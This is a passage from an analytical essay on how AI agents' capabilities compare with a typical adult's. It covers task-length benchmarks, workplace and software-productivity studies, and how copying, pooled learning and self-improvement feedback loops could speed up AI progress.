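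Witkin goes too far in concluding that the results show almost nothing about whether AI could soon replace many workers, since a model that can finish a day's programming without help is more persistent than one that stops after four minutes. The UK AI Security Institute found similar progress in its own tests, where the best models completed under 5% of software tasks longer than an hour in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. But the length of the programming tasks a model can complete is a poor guide to whether it has the agency a shop manager needs.

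### The same models at work

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at real tasks for their own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models got better, so the figures don't measure improvement on a fixed set of tasks.

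These rates are well below what METR's tests would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure allows for tasks that may have failed because the instructions were unclear or the tools broke. He calculates that projections from METR's tests are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

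Part of this gap comes from how people's times are measured. METR's times are for a skilled programmer who is new to the problem, and a specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR would count as 160 minutes could therefore count as 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Even with the full factor of ten, projections from the tests would still be three or four times too long.

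OpenAI's agents also seem to fail for reasons that have little to do with a task's length. On METR's tests, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the length of task Mythos Preview can handle to a quarter. OpenAI's agents complete almost half of tasks that take two to four hours, but they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. The kind of task is probably a better predictor of success than its length. The agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve starting one, and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models for users.

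### Office work, business and robots

Results for office work are similarly mixed. In GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience judged finished work without knowing who had produced it. Margondai and colleagues report that the professionals rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than a human expert in just under half of the tasks. This is better evidence about knowledge and skill than about agency, because a writer can produce an excellent document without being able to decide that the office needs it.

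OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the company's own results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The students who used unfamiliar software scored almost the same as Astra, but they took the original OSWorld, so the results don't show that Astra has reached their level. Agents have improved a lot since 2024, when the best ones completed about 30% of their tasks without help in a test that simulated a software company.

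Models do worse at keeping a business going, as in RetailBench's simulated supermarket and Luna's real shop. Both involve things METR's tasks leave out, such as limited money and decisions that affect later ones. Robots still fail at most household tasks, so an agent that had to stock its own shelves would be much less capable than a typical adult.

People also keep a lead on long AI research projects, even though models have the advantage that all the work happens on a computer. In one earlier comparison, the best agents scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a newer test that compares costs instead of hours. METR used a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time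 from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimates that each further 1% reduction cost about $2,500 of human work.

METR then let six AI models try, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. At the human rate, that would buy an improvement of about 4%. Opus 4.8 managed 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of two older models were due to chance. The best agents were cheaper than people only for small improvements, those costing up to about $3,300. METR's estimate of the human cost relies partly on interviews with just two contributors, so the break-even point could be quite different. The volunteers were among the best in the world at this task, and a typical adult with $10,000 would almost certainly have achieved nothing.

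### Judgement and learning from experience

METR's newest work tests judgement directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

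One likely reason is that developers can train models on problems whose answers software can check, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. In a survey and interviews, OpenAI's researchers generally said they were still better than the models at choosing promising ideas and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Staff who worked on GPT-6 Astra and its successor said that most of the main ideas behind those models came from people. One researcher doubted that people would keep this advantage.

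Such results put models below experts, but they don't show that models have worse judgement than the imagined agent, which has only the judgement of a typical adult. Most adults couldn't design a useful test of an AI system either. Luna's mistakes are more relevant because the job required no special training. A typical adult would probably have remembered their own attendance policy and kept enough staff to open the shop.

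The clearest difference between current models and the imagined agent is in how they learn. Margondai and colleagues note that a child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train language models on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Models also tend to lose old skills when developers train them on new material bit by bit, so commercial models usually don't learn permanently from their work. A model can keep notes, as Luna did, but they help only if it reads them later.

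Models may be getting better at learning within a single task. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which created and runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, says that Astra is much better than earlier models at solving unfamiliar environments and learns to do so more efficiently. His praise appears in OpenAI's own announcement, but his foundation is the one that runs the test. Learning the rules of a new puzzle in an afternoon is only part of a typical adult's ability to learn. A shop manager also has to remember in December what went wrong in June, and the imagined agent could do that without being retrained.

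## How fast copying and speed would widen the lead

The imagined agent and a human manager would both remember in December what went wrong in June. If each learns from one shop at a human pace, the agent pulls ahead only where its reading helps. Because the agent is software, its makers could widen its lead much faster by running it at a higher speed, keeping it working day and night, copying it, and merging what the copies learn (pooled learning).

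The thought experiment includes none of these advantages. Its agent persists and learns about as well as a typical adult, so it eventually gets tired or bored, and it gains one person's experience in a year. But anyone who had such an agent as a computer program could probably copy it the same day. An agent with only human agency might therefore stay that way only as long as its makers chose not to copy or enhance it.

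Sotala uses Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together outperform anything that exists now, and a quality superintelligence is vastly smarter than a person even at the same speed. Running the agent faster leads towards a speed superintelligence, and copying it towards a collective one. Neither makes a single copy smarter, although pooled learning could make every copy more skilled.

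### Longer hours, higher speed and more copies

Working without rest is the easiest advantage to calculate. A person who practises 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year takes five years to put in 10,000 hours. An agent that never stops takes less than 14 months. This gain happens only once, because there are no more hours in the week to add.

Thinking faster doesn't shorten the waiting involved in learning a skill. If 60% of the usual learning time is thinking and 40% is waiting for ovens, patients or customers, an agent that thinks ten times as fast needs 46% of the usual time. One that thinks a million times as fast still needs about 40%.

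Copies that don't share what they learn raise output but not skill. A thousand copies can serve a thousand customers at once, but after ten hours each is still a beginner with ten hours' practice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) mentions a chess game that shows how little an advantage in numbers can achieve. In 1999, Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed the position and voted on each move, with suggestions from four world-class players.

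Adding copies helps more when someone can recognise the right answer. If each copy has a 1% chance of finding a proof and the chances are independent, at least one of a thousand copies will almost certainly find it, and a program can check which one did. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because copies of one agent know the same things and tend to get stuck in the same places. The voters also had no program that could identify the best move.

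### How fast a thousand copies could learn together

Suppose a skill takes a person H hours to learn, and a share f of that learning has to wait for the world one step at a time, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If n copies divide up the rest and merge what they learn perfectly, the time they need is:

Hours = H × (f + (1 − f) / n)

With H at 10,000 hours, the formula gives these results:

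| Share that has to wait (f) | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000 copies working round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,090 hours | 110 hours | Under five days |
| 0.1 | 1,900 hours | 1,009 hours | Six weeks |
| 0.5 | 5,500 hours | 5,005 hours | Seven months |

Even in the slowest case, the agent learns in seven months what takes a person five years. But once there are a thousand copies, adding more saves little time unless f is very small. If half the learning has to wait, another million copies would save less than five hours.

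Working round the clock also requires the services the AI depends on to be available at night. If 1,009 hours of work depend on a shop that opens 40 hours a week, the work takes 25 weeks instead of six.

The answer depends mostly on f, which varies widely between skills. It is probably close to zero for writing proofs that a computer can check within seconds. It is much higher for running a shop, because Christmas comes only once a year. A thousand copies running a thousand shops would together have more experience of Christmas after one year than any manager gets in a lifetime, but they would have to wait another year to find out whether their new plan worked better. Much of what each copy learned about its own street would also be of little use to the others.

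The formula also assumes that copies never duplicate each other's work. Economists who study research have a rough correction for this. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that 100 times as much research effort in a year is worth only about 30 times as much, because people working at the same time repeat each other's work. The same correction would make a thousand copies worth about 178. Learning the skill would then take 156 hours instead of 110 with f at 0.01, and 1,051 hours instead of 1,009 with f at 0.1. Duplicated work therefore adds much less time than waiting does, unless very little waiting is needed.

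Pooling what the copies learn would also speed up the improvement described by the power law of practice. A thousand copies that each do a task ten times have 10,000 attempts between them, while a person would have to make all 10,000 herself. In the earlier example, that many attempts cut an hour's work to under four minutes.

### What current models can merge

All copies of a language model run the same network, so once developers have trained a lesson into it, every copy has that lesson. A surgeon, by contrast, has to teach each trainee separately.

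Getting the lesson into the network is harder. Before they release a model, developers pool learning on a very large scale by having many copies attempt problems whose answers software can check, then adjusting the shared network according to the results. This mostly stops after release, because commercial models usually don't learn permanently from their work, even if they talk to a million customers in a day.

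Developers can still collect records of that work and train the next model on them. The copies then get the lesson with the next release, and this delay counts towards f in the formula. If a company retrained its model every three months and a skill took ten rounds of trial and correction, learning the skill would take two and a half years, however many copies there were.

Copies can share written notes much sooner, but notes pass on facts, while practice also builds what Anderson called procedures. A copy that reads another copy's notes about an angry customer is like a trainee who reads a manual.

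The customer-support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied came closer to pooling experience, although people did the practising and the software only spread what they learned.

Models that learn continually from their own work would remove most of the delay. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that a future AI system might discover efficient methods for updating a model's network while it is in use. But they doubt that AI agents good at improving measurable results will soon find breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new environments.

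Current training also takes far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, very roughly 100,000 times as much by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate. The estimate is crude because it assumes that a model trained with that much computation would be about as capable as a person. But if it is anywhere near right, copies of the imagined agent could learn a great deal from much less experience than copies of a current model would need.

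### Where faster work gets stuck

Software development is a good test of how much of a gain in speed survives in practice, because nearly all the work happens on computers and leaves dated records. The results show how much today's tools speed up people, so they don't set an upper limit for an agent that could do the whole job.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

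AI accounted for only part of this increase. He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its previous level. Developers produced only about 12% more when they started using the tools, and the gain grew with use. It may have grown because people learned how to work with AI, but the models also improved during those months, and the study could not separate the two effects.

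The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work and by the end were reviewing 84% of pull requests.

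The company chose to ease this bottleneck by letting software do more of the checking, which kept output rising. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. That is only mildly reassuring, since undone changes are a crude measure of quality and problems that make code hard to maintain can take years to appear. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in the company's projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The older projects may depend more on things nobody wrote down, but they also used older technology, which might also explain the difference.

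A pull request is several steps away from a product that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The gains from AI tools shrank steadily from one stage to the next.

| What developers produced | Level after adopting all the AI tools (1 = before) |
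|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by proposing that code and the human work that follows it are poor substitutes for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two inputs can't replace each other at all. The study's estimate is 0.25. If code and human effort count equally at some stage, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output Q of that stage is:

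Q = (½X⁻³ + ½L⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code and L is the human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The study has some weaknesses. Developers decided for themselves when to adopt the tools, most of the data came from public projects, and a release may contain more improvements than it used to. Even so, a 17-fold increase in lines of code is a very poor measure of how much more software people finished.

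The imagined agent would get past some of these obstacles. Human reviewers slow the work because the tools cannot yet do all of it, but copies with an adult's judgement and some practice could test and review one another's code. They would need to be careful, because copies of one agent might all overlook the same mistake.

But more copies would not produce more customers. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four large software marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. Many of the extra apps had almost no users, perhaps because they were bad or because people had not found them yet.

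### What happens once AI matches all human researchers

Self-improvement is the extreme case of copying and pooled learning, in which the copies would work on making a better agent. Their successors would no longer be the agent in the thought experiment, but they could leave the human range much sooner than the original could by practising.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the important change comes when AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort grows much faster, because developers keep finding ways to run models of a given ability with less computing power and keep buying more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that efficiency improves about tenfold a year and that the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these gains would allow the number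 of AI researchers of the same ability to grow 25-fold each year.

That rate would probably not last, so they also work out a conservative case in which developers can no longer increase the size of training runs and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort would still grow fivefold a year. Over a decade, it would grow about ten-million-fold, while human research effort would grow by less than half.

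Progress would grow far less than research effort, because researchers duplicate one another's work and new ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Given both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end. Their conservative case goes well beyond that and would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

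The strongest objection, represented by f in the formula for pooled learning, is that some research has to wait. A drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to work, and some experiments can't start until others have finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse test a stricter version of their model, in which extra researchers run out of useful things to do because all the remaining work has to wait. In that version, ten million times the effort would raise productivity growth to 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% they would count as a tenfold acceleration. The margin is so small that they no longer consider the case clear, especially since this version ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

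They still expect rapid progress overall, because mathematics and computer science involve little waiting, simulations can replace some experiments, and researchers with almost unlimited time to think could design much better experiments. This is persuasive for technology as a whole, where progress in one field can make up for delays in another, but less so for a particular skill. An AI learning to run a shop, for example, would still have to wait until next Christmas to learn from that season's trade, however fast mathematics advanced.

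Growth in research effort is also a poor measure of how good each AI researcher is. The 25-fold estimate assumes that developers use all their gains to run more systems of the same ability. Together, these systems could outperform every research institute on earth even if none was better than the best human scientist. How long AI stays comparable to people would then depend on whether it is compared with a person or an organisation.

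The imagined agent would also start with a typical adult's judgement and no research experience, so its copies would first have to learn to do research this well. If a tenth of that learning had to wait and the rest could be pooled, a thousand copies would need six weeks. But practice might not give them a leading scientist's sense of which questions are worth asking. In that case, more copies would mostly produce more ordinary research.

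### Whether improvement could keep itself going

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that this doesn't follow, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the machines might have to wait for something they can't produce themselves.

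MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first successful office photocopier, in 1959, which saved researchers trips to the library, including those who were designing the next photocopier. This feedback loop faded almost at once. A feedback loop in AI research could fade in the same way if, for instance, one generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that generation could improve its successor only 1.5 times.

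Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop must be for progress in AI to speed up without any increase in human researchers or computing power. Three numbers, multiplied together, have to exceed one:

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. The number e is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and c is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms.

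Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Based on past models, c appears to be about 6.5. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each one-point gain in a model's score has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a recent survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, so on this estimate the loop is not yet strong enough. An increase of 15% per point would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

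The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. Faster engineers also don't speed up research in proportion, because much of it depends on computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs.

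However, an average can hide a recent increase. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points and to four times that starting level over the last six. The recent gain would then be about 18% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of roughly even odds is compatible with this, because it concerns a later stage, when AI can take over the research.

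An acceleration could also stop soon after it began. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training consists of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the computing and AI cuts the amount one needs by a factor of a thousand, the total falls only by about half. The same arithmetic applies to a thousand copies learning a skill when half the learning has to wait.

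Faster progress in AI research might not spread to other work either. AI could advance very quickly where results are easy to check, as in software development and mathematics, while its ability to manage a shop improved at the old pace. The calculation leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which better models earn more money and that income pays for more chips.

Most of the evidence that the loop is getting stronger comes from the companies themselves. Besides the survey, Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months. That figure reflects how much the company now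 relies on these models but doesn't measure how much faster its research goes.

The studies of programmers are reasons for caution about such figures. Lines of code rose far more than finished releases in the GitHub data, so Anthropic's eightfold increase could reflect a much smaller gain in research. People are also unreliable judges of their own speed. He and colleagues cite early studies in which programmers liked AI tools that had little or no measurable effect on their work, and a later trial in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If Anthropic's true gain were twofold, it would be only about 4% per index point.
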